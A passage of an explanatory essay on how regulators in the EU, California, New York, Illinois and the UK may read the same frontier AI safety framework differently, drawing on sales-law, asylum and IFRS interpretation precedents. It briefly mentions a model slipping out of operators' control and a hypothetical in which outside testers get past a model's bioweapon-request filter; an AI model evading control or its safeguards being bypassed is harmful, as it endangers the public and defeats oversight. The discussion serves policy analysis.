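# How different jurisdictions may read the same AI safety commitment

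## Which AI safety promises have several official readers

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. The risks are of the kind that could kill many people: a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, say, or one that slips out of its operators' control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists others from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. (METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models.)

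Most frameworks set capability thresholds. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests how close its models are to it, and promises certain safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, used such thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

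A safety promise that contains a vague word depends on how someone interprets it. If a company promises to release a model only when its safeguards are "adequate", someone has to decide what "adequate" means. At first, only the company did. Now several public authorities can also decide, each for itself, and a large developer typically gives them all the same main framework.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

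Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR. The practice became a joint promise on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

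The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and AGORA's online archive reproduces it in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it planned to stay below them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

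Although strongly worded, these commitments are voluntary and have no legal force. The text sets no penalty and names no body to hear complaints or decide what "adequately" requires. The nearest thing to an official reader is a company's home government, that of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies promised to give trusted actors, including home governments, details too sensitive to publish. A home government might therefore learn more than the public does, but the commitments give it no power to rule that a company has broken them. Companies may also change their approach, as long as they explain the change publicly.

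At the end of the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed only to work on the problem, and the companies went ahead and wrote their own thresholds.

Legislators then based laws on the voluntary documents. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), opens with legislative findings, including that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislators adopted this finding nearly word for word. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes and proposals from the Washington think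 tank CSIS, finds that in other states, too, modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law while the most demanding ones have failed.

SB 53 turns a large developer's safety promises into legal duties. It requires the developer to write a framework covering ten listed topics, publish it and comply with it, and it sets a penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law does not fix a level of safety that a model must reach. Under this kind of law, a loosely worded sentence in a framework, which used to be an embarrassment at worst, can become the subject of a lawsuit. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is putting the law into practice, similarly describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check what the companies claim.

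New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show that they have done so. The Code includes writing a framework and following it.

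### The authorities and their powers

**The European Union.** A developer that has signed the Code must send its safety framework to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It must also send the Office a report on each covered model before putting that model on the EU market. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, as METR sets out in its comparison of the European and American rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must satisfy the Office by other adequate means.

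California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, splits reporting and enforcement between two bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, and regular summaries of the risks developers see in using their models internally. It cannot penalise a developer for breaking its framework. Only the attorney general can do that, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, so a judge may ultimately decide what the framework meant.

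California may soon stop leaving companies to draft their own safety commitments. In November 2026 the state government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals. Two recent California statutes on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not require any developer to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so SB 53 remains the law that binds developers.

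New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A January amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) set that date. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will receive incident reports within 72 hours and summaries of internal risk assessments. It will also keep a register of large developers, who may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

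In New York, the department shares enforcement with the attorney general. The department can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, but the attorney general has to sue over a breach of a framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The department also has a general power to make rules under the Act, so it could publish its view of what the law requires before any case reaches a court. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to the state's.

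**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Capitol News Illinois). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, when incident reporting also begins. The duties to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year start on 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires the annual audit.

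The state's emergency management agency and attorney general both receive incident reports within 72 hours and review them. Only the attorney general can sue over a framework, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. A private auditor interprets the framework before these officials do, because it has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency rules. METR reads this as a procedural check on whether the developer did what the Act and its own framework call for, not on whether the model is safe.

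**The United Kingdom.** Britain helped launch the Seoul commitments and still hosts their official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which last recorded new signatories in February 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but as of early December 2026 Britain had no frontier AI statute. A British minister who thought a company had broken its Seoul promise could say so in public, but would have no frontier AI law under which to fine it.

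At the end of 2026, the AI Office and California's attorney general are the only enforcers on this list whose powers over frameworks are already in effect. New York's attorney general joins them within weeks, and the Illinois attorney general a year later. The list may well grow, since CSIS counts similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and no federal law on frameworks displaces the state ones. All three state laws provide that their duties apply in addition to any a developer has under other law, so complying with one does not excuse a developer from the others.

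### Why accounting is a useful comparison

Company accounting has had a similar arrangement for two decades. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body based in London, writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which well over a hundred jurisdictions have adopted. The board cannot punish a company that misapplies a standard. National authorities, usually securities regulators, do that, and in the EU they coordinate through the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Officials in Germany, Australia and Brazil therefore interpret the same paragraphs, many of which depend on words such as "probable" or "significant". These words leave about as much room for judgement as "adequate" does in a safety framework. Unlike AI, accounting also has a committee that answers questions about what a standard means.

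AI differs from accounting in two ways that make agreement among authorities harder. The IASB has no stake in how any company's accounts turn out, whereas an AI developer writes the framework by which authorities will judge it, and can rewrite it. The AI laws are also separate texts, though the American ones resemble each other, while accounting enforcers share one text and one official interpreter. If national enforcers have still come to read the accounting standards differently, AI authorities probably will do the same with AI commitments. Where accounting enforcers do agree, their agreement may depend partly on arrangements that nobody has yet built for AI.

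This raises two practical questions. The first is whether a developer can arrange its affairs so that the authority most likely to read its commitment generously will judge it. The second is whether one authority's reading will prevail, either because governments appoint that authority or because the others get used to following whichever one rules first.

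## What counts as reading the same promise differently

A divergent reading exists only where two authorities give the same words different meanings. Authorities can reach opposite results about the same conduct by the same developer for other reasons. They may be applying different words, they may disagree about the facts, or they may agree that the developer broke its promise but disagree about whether the breach is worth pursuing.

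The distinction matters because each kind of difference has its own remedy. Legislatures can remove a difference in wording by copying each other's text, and authorities can narrow a disagreement about facts by sharing test results. A single interpreter helps only when jurisdictions disagree about what the same words mean, so anyone who counts every conflicting outcome as a conflict of interpretation will expect too much of that interpreter.

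### One promise before two authorities

Under the Seoul promise, developers set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". Suppose countries A and B have both made this promise legally binding. A developer sets its threshold at a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It builds such a model, adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, judges the filter adequate and releases the model. Outside testers then get past the filter in a few of their attempts, and both countries investigate.

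If B's law uses "reasonably mitigated" where A's uses "adequately mitigated", any conflict between the two authorities may come from the difference in wording. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats the fragmentation of AI governance largely as this kind of problem, and recommends "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. But A and B could adopt the same sentence and still disagree about what it requires.

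Suppose they have done so. A's authority takes "adequately" to mean that the filter must in fact keep the risk below the threshold. B's takes it to mean that the developer must have competently assessed the risk and concluded that it would stay below. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, offers some support for each reading. Under one paragraph, companies are to monitor the "adequacy of mitigations" and add more where needed "to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds", which favours A. Under another, they may keep developing and deploying a model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below, which favours B because it makes the company's own assessment the test. The readings are divergent because A finds a breach and B does not on identical facts.

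Even if B accepts A's meaning, the two may disagree about whether the filter kept the risk below the threshold. A's experts might think a determined beginner could repeat what the testers did, while B's think only specialists could. AI leaves a lot of room for such disputes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators often have no stable ground truth to test a model against, so they infer safety from a comparison ("no worse than" an existing system) or from proxies such as expert consensus. Two competent teams can draw different conclusions from that kind of evidence even when they agree on what every word of the promise means.

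Questions of fact and questions of meaning are harder to separate than they look, though. If B's authority finds this filter unproven because nobody independent tested it, it is judging the evidence. But if it announces that no safeguard is ever "adequate" without independent testing, it is reading the word itself as including that requirement.

Finally, suppose that both authorities conclude that the developer broke its promise. A sues, but B sends a warning letter because the developer has since repaired the filter and B's few lawyers have more serious cases. The authorities disagree only about what to do next. Legal Action Group's *Issues of judgment*, a guide to how tribunals decide cases, draws a similar distinction between judgement and discretion. Tribunals may analyse the same facts differently, but they cannot pick their findings by preference. When a tribunal has a discretion, several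 answers may be appropriate, and it chooses among them. A and B have this kind of choice about whether to sue, but not about whether the filter worked.

### A vague word with more than one right answer

"Adequately" is vague, so two authorities may reach different results without either being wrong. Is that a divergent reading?

A British competition case shows how rational decision-makers can disagree about whether the same word applies. The dispute in *Regina v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport Ltd* (1993) was about whether a merger of bus companies affected a "substantial" part of the United Kingdom. The House of Lords first ruled out the wrong senses of "substantial", a step that allowed no latitude. The remaining meaning was still so imprecise that different decision-makers, "each acting rationally", might apply it to the same facts and disagree. Judges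 would overturn such a decision only if it was too aberrant to count as rational.

The same two steps apply to "adequately". Whether the word refers to the actual risk or to the quality of the developer's assessment is a question of meaning. Once A and B agree that it refers to the actual risk, one may still accept a filter that fails twice in a hundred attempts while the other does not. They are then applying the same test but reaching different judgements within the range it permits.

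An authority might try to defend any reading by saying that it falls within a permissible range. The British government made this argument in an asylum case. Germany had refused asylum to Lul Adan, a Somali from a minority clan, and she had gone on to Britain. The 1951 Refugee Convention bound both countries to protect people with a well-founded fear of being "persecuted". Germany took the word to cover only persecution attributable to a state, and Somalia no longer had a functioning state. British courts took it to cover anyone whose own state could not protect them. British law allowed the government to return Adan to Germany only if Germany would not send her elsewhere "otherwise than in accordance with the Convention". The government argued that the German interpretation was legitimate, even if Britain did not share it.

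In *R v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex parte Adan* (2000), the House of Lords rejected the argument. Lord Steyn held that a treaty has one true meaning and that national courts must look for it without being guided by their own legal culture. Lord Slynn added that states might carry out a single interpretation in different ways, and that Britain could accept those differences.

The two rulings are consistent because an authority can have a range of answers open to it when it applies a treaty's meaning, even though, in the British judges' view, the treaty does not offer a range of meanings. Rejecting another country's reading also does not imply that the country acted in bad faith. *‘International Meaning’* (Endicott, 2002) compares this to judges on the same appeal court, who dissent from each other freely and do not treat dissent as an insult.

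### One text and no common court

Sales law has a longer record of this problem. The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) dates from 1980, provides common rules for cross-border sales, and had 74 member states by 2010. It has no supreme court. Hackney (2001), in *Is the United Nations Convention on the International Sale of Goods Achieving Uniformity?*, explains that only domestic courts and arbitrators interpret it, and that merchants have shown little interest in a body that would review their rulings, because review would cause delay.

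The convention has no court of its own, but Article 7(1) requires anyone interpreting it to have regard to "its international character and to the need to promote uniformity in its application", and to good faith in international trade. According to a digest of court decisions from the UN commission responsible for the convention (UNCITRAL, 2016), a number of courts take this to mean that they must read the convention "autonomously", on its own terms, and not through national law. Some also consider themselves bound to take foreign rulings into account, but several have said expressly that those rulings are only persuasive, so a German judge may have to consider what an Italian court decided but does not have to follow it.

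Courts often read the convention through their own law anyway. John Honnold, who was secretary of the UN commission while it was developing the text, called this the "homeward trend". Flechtner (2007), in *Article 79 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts*, quotes him as explaining that "The mind sees what the mind has means of seeing." Lawyers spend years learning one country's sales law and then see it in an international text that only resembles it. In 2008, a federal court in New York twice used American domestic sales law to "clarify" the convention because, it said, there was virtually no American case law on it, though Schwenzer (2010), in *The Application of the CISG in Light of National Law*, counts close to a hundred American cases by then. German courts have a better reputation, but only one of the ten most recent German decisions that Schwenzer checked cited a foreign ruling.

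Schwenzer uses "homeward trend" for three habits, but only the first is a divergent reading. Some courts interpret the convention's words as if they were the domestic equivalents. Others never apply the convention. Australian courts had applied it in just eight cases in more than twenty years, and Schwenzer thinks it very likely that in many others nobody in the courtroom realised it was the governing law. Still others let a buyer sue under a domestic rule, such as negligent misrepresentation, alongside the convention. In the last two habits, the court is applying different words.

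### The fortnight and the month

The best-known conflict concerns a buyer who receives defective goods. Under Article 39(1), the buyer loses the right to rely on the defect unless he notifies the seller "within a reasonable time" after he discovered it or ought to have done so. German domestic law is very strict about such notices, and German courts at first applied the same strictness to Article 39(1), allowing only a few days. Since a German Supreme Court ruling of 3 November 1999, they have generally allowed about a month for giving notice. The Austrian Supreme Court, in decisions beginning on 15 October 1998, has favoured about fourteen days for inspecting the goods and giving notice together, and according to Schwenzer it still did so in 2010. A buyer who complained three weeks after delivery would normally have been in time in Germany but too late in Austria.

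*Analysis of the Cultural Homeward Trend in International Sales Law* denies that this is a conflict of readings. It argues that the convention names no period, so a court that picks a reasonable one has not violated Article 7(1). On this view, the fortnight and the month are both within the permitted range, like two opinions about what counts as a "substantial" part of the country.

That is a good defence of different results in two cases, since a machine part may deserve more time than a crate of fruit. It works less well for a standard period that a court adopts before it looks at the goods. The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of scholars that publishes opinions on the convention, holds that no fixed period, "whether 14 days, one month or otherwise", is reasonable in the abstract. It also holds that the convention requires separate periods for inspection and for notice, whereas the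 Austrian fortnight combines them. These disagreements are about what the convention's words require of every buyer, so the German and Austrian courts do read the words differently. On the Council's view, both courts would be wrong if they treated their standard periods as fixed.

Schwenzer calls the Austrian court stubborn but is not a neutral observer, since the one-month standard goes back to Schwenzer's own commentary, according to Andersen (2012). Courts within one country also seldom all agree on a reading. In 2008, an appeal court in Cologne was still assuming two weeks.

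Differences in legal background help explain the gap. American courts mostly regard the notice rule as protection against fraud by buyers who delay, and in most cases they have accepted periods longer than a month, as Schwenzer found in an earlier article, *The Noble Month (Arts. 38, 39 CISG)* (2005). A court's view of a rule's purpose can change how it reads an ordinary word such as "reasonable". Similarly, a regulator used to supervising banks may read "adequately" as requiring sound procedures, while a disaster agency may read it as requiring that nobody gets hurt.

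### Separate laws and translations

The sales convention is a single instrument, so a court can misread it. AI laws are separate instruments, even where their wording matches. If California and New York each enacted the same sentence about adequate mitigation, the highest court of each state could give it a different meaning without making a mistake, because each would be interpreting its own state's law. The readings would still diverge, and a developer that has to satisfy both states would have the same problem as if one court had erred. In practice, the AI laws also have their own statutory definitions, so two sentences that appear to match may differ in wording once those definitions are included.

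Two legal systems can also read a promise the same way and still reach different results. UNCITRAL reports that courts disagree about whether the sales convention itself settles who bears the burden of proof or leaves that to domestic law. Two courts might therefore agree on what "reasonable time" means but reach opposite results on thin evidence, because one puts the burden on the buyer and the other on the seller.

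Translation is harder to classify. The sales convention has six official languages, which is one reason Lazerow (2019), in *Uniform Interpretation of CISG*, considers uniform application nearly impossible, though still worth seeking. German is not among the six. One court cited in the UN digest held that judges faced with an ambiguity should go back to the original versions and give most weight to the English, because the negotiators had worked mainly in English.

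Whether two authorities are reading the same promise differently depends partly on the status of the version each one uses. Suppose a Korean official works from an unofficial translation that renders "adequately" with a word closer to "sufficiently", and finds a breach that a British official would not. If the Korean official would change the finding on seeing the English, the two were working from different words, so this is not a divergent reading. If both language versions are official, they are one legal text, and neither side can dismiss the other's version as a mere translation. A lasting disagreement about what that text requires is then a divergent reading.

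### Evidence that the difference lies in the reading

Conflicting outcomes prove very little on their own. Endicott reports that Britain gave asylum to 80 per cent of applicants from Algeria and France to only 5 per cent. A gap that wide suggests a difference of principle, but the two countries might also have received different kinds of applicants, or believed them to different degrees. The *Adan* litigation is much better evidence. All sides accepted that Germany would probably send Adan back to Somalia and that Britain, if it believed her account, would not. They also agreed that this was because Germany required a state to be behind the persecution. The text and the facts were the same, so only the meaning of "persecuted" could explain the difference.

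An investigator comparing two decisions on an AI commitment would first need to check that the operative words match, along with any definitions attached to them. Each authority must also have stated what it takes the words to require, in terms general enough to apply to the next developer. The deciding test is whether the authorities would still disagree if each accepted the other's findings of fact. If authority A would clear the developer after accepting authority B's view of the filter, they disagree about the filter rather than about what the commitment requires. In 2011, European companies wrote down the same Greek government bonds by very different amounts. That dispute was hard to classify because it mixed questions about an accounting standard with questions about the state of the market.

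If both authorities state the same test and their experts agree on a filter's failure rate, but the authorities disagree about whether that rate is good enough, they probably differ in judgement. A series of cases can show otherwise. If A rejects every filter that ever fails and B accepts every filter that follows industry practice, regardless of the model or the danger, they are applying different tests, even if they use the same phrase to describe them.

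An enforcer's inaction is the weakest evidence of how it reads a commitment. If it closes a file without explanation, it may have thought the safeguards adequate, the evidence thin or the case too expensive, and an outsider cannot tell which. A settlement in which the developer pays but admits nothing leaves the same uncertainty, unless the enforcer also publishes its view of what the commitment required. A published finding of compliance, by contrast, gives a reading that others can compare with their own.

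## How the IFRS Interpretations Committee settles what an accounting standard means

Accountants can send a disputed point to the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which publishes an answer meant for every country that uses the standards, whereas lawyers who work with the sales convention have to live with disagreement between national courts. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent organisation, appoint the Committee's 14 voting members. Until 1996, staff at the standard-setter answered such questions privately. A first committee took over the job that year, and the present one succeeded it in 2002 (Ramassa and Quagli, *Interpreting IFRS*, 2024).

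A typical question concerns rented software. A company pays for access to a payroll program that runs on the supplier's servers, and pays the supplier another large sum to set it up. The company might treat the setup payment as an asset and spread the cost over several years, or as an expense that reduces this year's profit. The standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, predates cloud software and does not mention it. The Committee answered the question in April 2021, and many companies had to change their accounts as a result.

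### From a question to an agenda decision

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (revised April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Anyone with a stake in financial reporting may submit a question. The Committee often consults national standard-setters about it, and the Foundation's staff write a paper with a recommendation. The members then debate the paper at a public meeting, with at least ten of them present. They vote according to their own views and do not represent a firm or a country.

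The Committee first decides whether the standards need changing, and the Handbook sets four conditions for that. First, the matter must have widespread effect, which means that the transaction is common or likely to become so, and that companies account for it in different ways, or are likely to, with a material effect on those concerned. Second, the existing standards must lack an adequate basis for working out the answer. Third, the Committee must be able to resolve the matter efficiently within the existing standards and the IASB's general principles. Fourth, the matter must be narrow enough to handle efficiently, but not so narrow that the work would not be worth doing.

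If a question meets all four conditions, a simple majority of the members present decides whether to draft a formal Interpretation or to recommend that the IASB make a small amendment. If the question fails any of them, the Committee explains why in an agenda decision.

The term "agenda decision" is misleading. Formally, the decision only announces that no standard-setting project will follow. But the reason is often that existing standards already provide an adequate basis for an answer, and the Committee then typically includes that answer in the decision. The part that matters to companies is this answer, which the Handbook calls "explanatory material".

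The Committee first publishes a tentative decision and normally allows 60 days for comments. It may then confirm the decision, revise it and consult again, or reconsider whether the standards need changing. A confirmed decision goes to the IASB at its next practicable public meeting. Board members may object to the conclusion that no standard-setting is needed, or that the decision does not change the standards' requirements. If four or more object, the Committee cannot publish the decision, and the IASB chooses what to do next.

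### How a formal Interpretation differs

An Interpretation becomes part of the standards, so it has to pass more votes. Under the IFRS Foundation's procedure, a draft goes out for comment only if no more than four Committee members and no more than three IASB members object. The public normally has at least 90 days to respond. The Committee then votes on the final text, and the IASB must ratify it by a supermajority of nine votes on a board of 14, or eight on a smaller one. Each Interpretation also has an effective date that gives countries time to write it into their law.

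An agenda decision is easier for the IASB to block than an Interpretation, but it needs no active support from the board. On a board of 14, four members can stop an agenda decision by objecting, and members who stay silent do not count as objecting. An Interpretation needs nine votes, so six members can block it by voting against it or abstaining.

The Committee rarely issues Interpretations. By Ramassa and Quagli's count, it issued 23 between 2002 and 2019, compared with 325 agenda decisions, and only three of the 23 came after 2012. This is partly deliberate, because IFRS standards rely on general principles. The IASB's first chairman, David Tweedie, warned in 2002 that many board members did not want a stream of interpretations that would in essence become rules. When the IFRS Foundation consulted on the latest revision of its handbook, a few respondents complained that the threshold for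 changing a standard seemed very high, according to the Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026).

In the European Union, the choice between an Interpretation and an agenda decision also has a legal consequence. Companies there apply the standards as the EU has adopted them, and Interpretations go through the same adoption process, but agenda decisions do not. *Conclusions on IFRIC Rejection Notes* (2007), a joint paper by the EU's securities regulators (CESR, the predecessor of ESMA), its main business federation (BUSINESSEUROPE) and its accountancy profession (FEE), states that agenda decisions, then known as rejection notes, had "no official status within Europe" for this reason. The EU can therefore decline to adopt an Interpretation, but has no equivalent step at which to decline an agenda decision.

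### An explanation that companies must follow

Paragraphs 8.4 to 8.6 of the Handbook set out the status of agenda decisions, and they are hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 8.4, an agenda decision "cannot add or change requirements" in the standards and only explains how they apply to the facts described. Under paragraph 8.5, a company must nevertheless apply the standards in a way that reflects the explanation. The IFRS Foundation connects the two by holding that the explanation takes its authority from the standards themselves. On this view, if IAS 38 already requires companies to treat a certain cost as an expense, an agenda decision with the same conclusion only points out a duty they already had.

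The argument works if the standard had only one correct meaning all along. Lord Steyn took that view of treaties in the *Adan* asylum case, and it would support the Foundation here. But questions usually reach the Committee because competent accountants disagree. The CESR, BUSINESSEUROPE and FEE paper accepted that the doubt was genuine in almost all cases, and that a company's earlier method should be presumed to rest on a reasonable interpretation. So a company that could defend either of two methods to its auditor before the decision can usually defend only one afterwards, even though the wording of the standard has not changed.

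If the explanation gives a company "additional insights" that change its understanding of the standard, paragraph 8.6 of the Handbook entitles the company to "sufficient time" to decide whether to change its method and to make any change. It may need to collect new information or adapt its computer systems. The Handbook sets no deadline. How much time is sufficient depends on the company's circumstances, but the Foundation expects it to act promptly and to consider whether it should tell investors that a change is coming.

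This allowance is hard to reconcile with the theory that the decision only points out an existing duty. On that theory, a company that takes six months to comply is breaching the standard for six months with the Foundation's permission. A new duty, however, should have gone through the longer procedure for changing a standard. The allowance makes more sense as a practical concession, since few finance departments could recalculate several years of figures in the weeks before their accounts are due.

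### The dispute over rejection notes

The Committee's decisions had less force under its 2007 rules, which treated them as a historical record and not as part of the standards. Auditors and regulators relied on them anyway. The CESR, BUSINESSEUROPE and FEE paper called them an important source of guidance and put the burden of proof on any company whose accounting appeared inconsistent with a decision.

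In return, companies got some protection from embarrassment. A company that changes its accounts after an agenda decision may be adopting a new policy or correcting an error. Under IAS 8, the standard on such changes, it restates earlier years the same way in either case, but the legal consequences can differ. The 2007 paper advised that while Europe was still getting used to IFRS, companies could usually report the facts of a change without saying whether it was a new policy or a correction.

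*Agenda Rejection Notices*, an IFRS Foundation staff paper written for the IASB in early 2012, called the correction of an error "the Scarlet Letter of financial reporting". As Ramassa and Quagli quote it, the paper warned that readers would at best wonder how competent managers and auditors could have made the error, and at worst doubt the integrity of the people involved and think about suing.

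On 20 July 2011, six years after Europe adopted IFRS, ESMA declared the transitional period over in *Retrospective Adjustments to Financial Statements Following Rejection Notes*. Much of the statement repeats the 2007 paper almost word for word, including that companies should consider rejection notes carefully, apply IAS 8 if they change their accounts, and disclose why. But ESMA left out the advice that companies could usually avoid labelling the change. It also referred specifically to notes "concluding that IFRSs are sufficiently clear". If a standard was clear, a company that applied it differently looks as if it made a mistake.

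In *ESMA expresses revised view on IFRS Interpretations Committee agenda rejection statements* (2011), the accounting news site IAS Plus reported this as a change of position. It wrote that the regulators had previously held that rejection notes should not lead companies to restate earlier years. That is hard to reconcile with the joint paper of January 2007, which gave model wording for a company that had restated them. The change was narrower than IAS Plus suggested and mostly concerned how much benefit of the doubt a company could expect.

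On 9 November 2011, BusinessEurope, the federation that had joined in the 2007 paper, raised the statement with ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor, in a public letter, Chauvin's *Retrospective adjustments to financial statements following rejection notes* (2011). Without the transitional arrangement, any company BusinessEurope represented that followed a new rejection note could no longer count on regulators to presume that its old accounts had been reasonable.

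In another statement that July, about government debt, ESMA described the Committee as the body that provides "the authoritative guidance on the interpretation of IFRSs". ESMA did not claim the power to interpret the standards itself. But in this period the European regulators were treating the Committee's rejection notes as more binding than the Committee's own rules did.

IAS Plus' *IFRS Interpretations Committee Discussions* records that the IASB discussed the continuing problems at its March 2012 meeting. A new Handbook in 2013 lengthened the comment period from 30 to 60 days and described rejection notices as "helpful, informative and persuasive", but not mandatory. Ramassa and Quagli recount that the IASB tried again in 2017, proposing to relax the duty to restate earlier years for companies that changed a policy because of an agenda decision. The proposal revived the argument about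 the decisions' status, and the IASB dropped the proposal.

The Foundation settled the question in August 2020. It dropped the name "rejection notice", adopted the rule that explanatory material has the authority of the standards, promised companies sufficient time to comply, and gave the IASB its power to object. David Hardidge, an Australian financial reporting specialist, told the accountancy magazine INTHEBLACK that an agenda decision was a "mini-interpretation" and mandatory by implication. The accounting firm KPMG told companies that the effect on their accounts could be material and they might have to make changes in their next financial statements, even interim ones. The AASB, Australia's standard-setter, reproduces the Foundation's wording on its website in *IFRS IC Agenda Decisions*.

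The April 2026 revision was more modest. The Foundation received 39 comment letters on the whole Handbook, and most of the changes concerning the Committee recorded its existing practice. One was the two-part meaning of "widespread effect". Another was a rule that the IASB withdraws an agenda decision when the requirements it explains change, and updates the references when those requirements only move to a new standard. The 2007 paper had already called for outdated notes to be withdrawn. According to Forvis Mazars' *Fourteenth compilation of IFRS IC agenda decisions published* (2026), the latest compilation makes this kind of update, replacing references in older decisions to IAS 1, which IFRS 18 is about to supersede.

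The IFRS Foundation reports that, according to feedback since 2020, the stronger status of agenda decisions has made them more effective in supporting consistent application. The Foundation's own summary of this feedback does not measure whether companies' accounts became more alike. The Foundation also put off the question of what the Committee should do when a standard gives a definite answer that produces unhelpful information for investors. Some respondents had raised this, and the Foundation replied that most such suggestions went beyond the scope of the revision.

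### What the cloud software decision did to profits

The Committee based its April 2021 decision on the control test in IAS 38. Under that test, a company has an intangible asset only if it controls a resource, meaning that it can obtain the future benefits and keep others from having them. The Committee concluded that a customer who rents software on a supplier's servers often has no such asset to record for the set-up work, because the supplier controls the software and adapting it creates nothing separate that the customer controls. The customer records the cost as an expense unless the work creates something it does control, such as extra code that it owns and can keep from others.

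Suppose a company signs a five-year contract and pays the supplier €10 million for set-up work at the start of the first year. Before counting that payment, it earns €30 million a year. If it treats the payment as an asset, it charges €2 million against profit each year and reports €28 million. If it treats the payment as an expense, it charges the whole €10 million in the first year and reports €20 million for that year.

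| Profit, ignoring tax | Set-up cost as an asset | Set-up cost as an expense |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | €28 million | €20 million |
| Each of years 2 to 5 | €28 million | €30 million |
| Five-year total | €140 million | €140 million |

The company pays the same cash and earns the same total profit in both cases, but the second method makes its first year look much worse and the later years slightly better.

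Suppose the company has been using the first method when the Committee publishes its decision in year 3. By the end of year 2 it has charged €4 million and still shows an asset of €6 million. Restating its accounts removes that €6 million from its assets and from its shareholders' equity. Reported profit falls from €28 million to €20 million for year 1 and rises from €28 million to €30 million for year 2. A large company with dozens of such contracts would first have to go through old invoices to separate set-up work from other project costs. The promise of sufficient time allows for this kind of task.

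The decision resolved one disagreement about what IAS 38 means, but companies still have to use judgement about the facts of each contract. If the supplier's set-up work is not distinct from access to the software, the company recognises the expense as it receives the access. In the example, it would again charge €2 million a year and report the same profits as in the first column, but its balance sheet would show a prepayment instead of an intangible asset. Two companies with similar contracts can still report different profits if one regards the set-up work as a distinct service and the other does not.

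Agenda decisions can also be unpopular. In 2019 the Committee decided that companies should treat cryptocurrency as inventory if they hold it for sale in the ordinary course of business, and otherwise as an intangible asset, the category that includes patents. Ramassa and Quagli note that even some IASB members criticised this decision, and cite earlier researchers who thought it showed the limits of the Committee's procedure for handling new kinds of transaction.

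### How the answers grew longer

The best evidence on how the Committee's practice developed comes from the same study, which Ramassa and Quagli published in the accounting journal *Abacus*. They collected all 325 agenda decisions from 2002 to 2019 and set aside 47 that passed the question to the IASB or dealt with minor maintenance. They read the remaining 278 and sorted them by how much guidance each gave. A decision counted as full guidance if it substantially resolved the question, and as partial guidance if it helped but left the outcome to each company's judgement.

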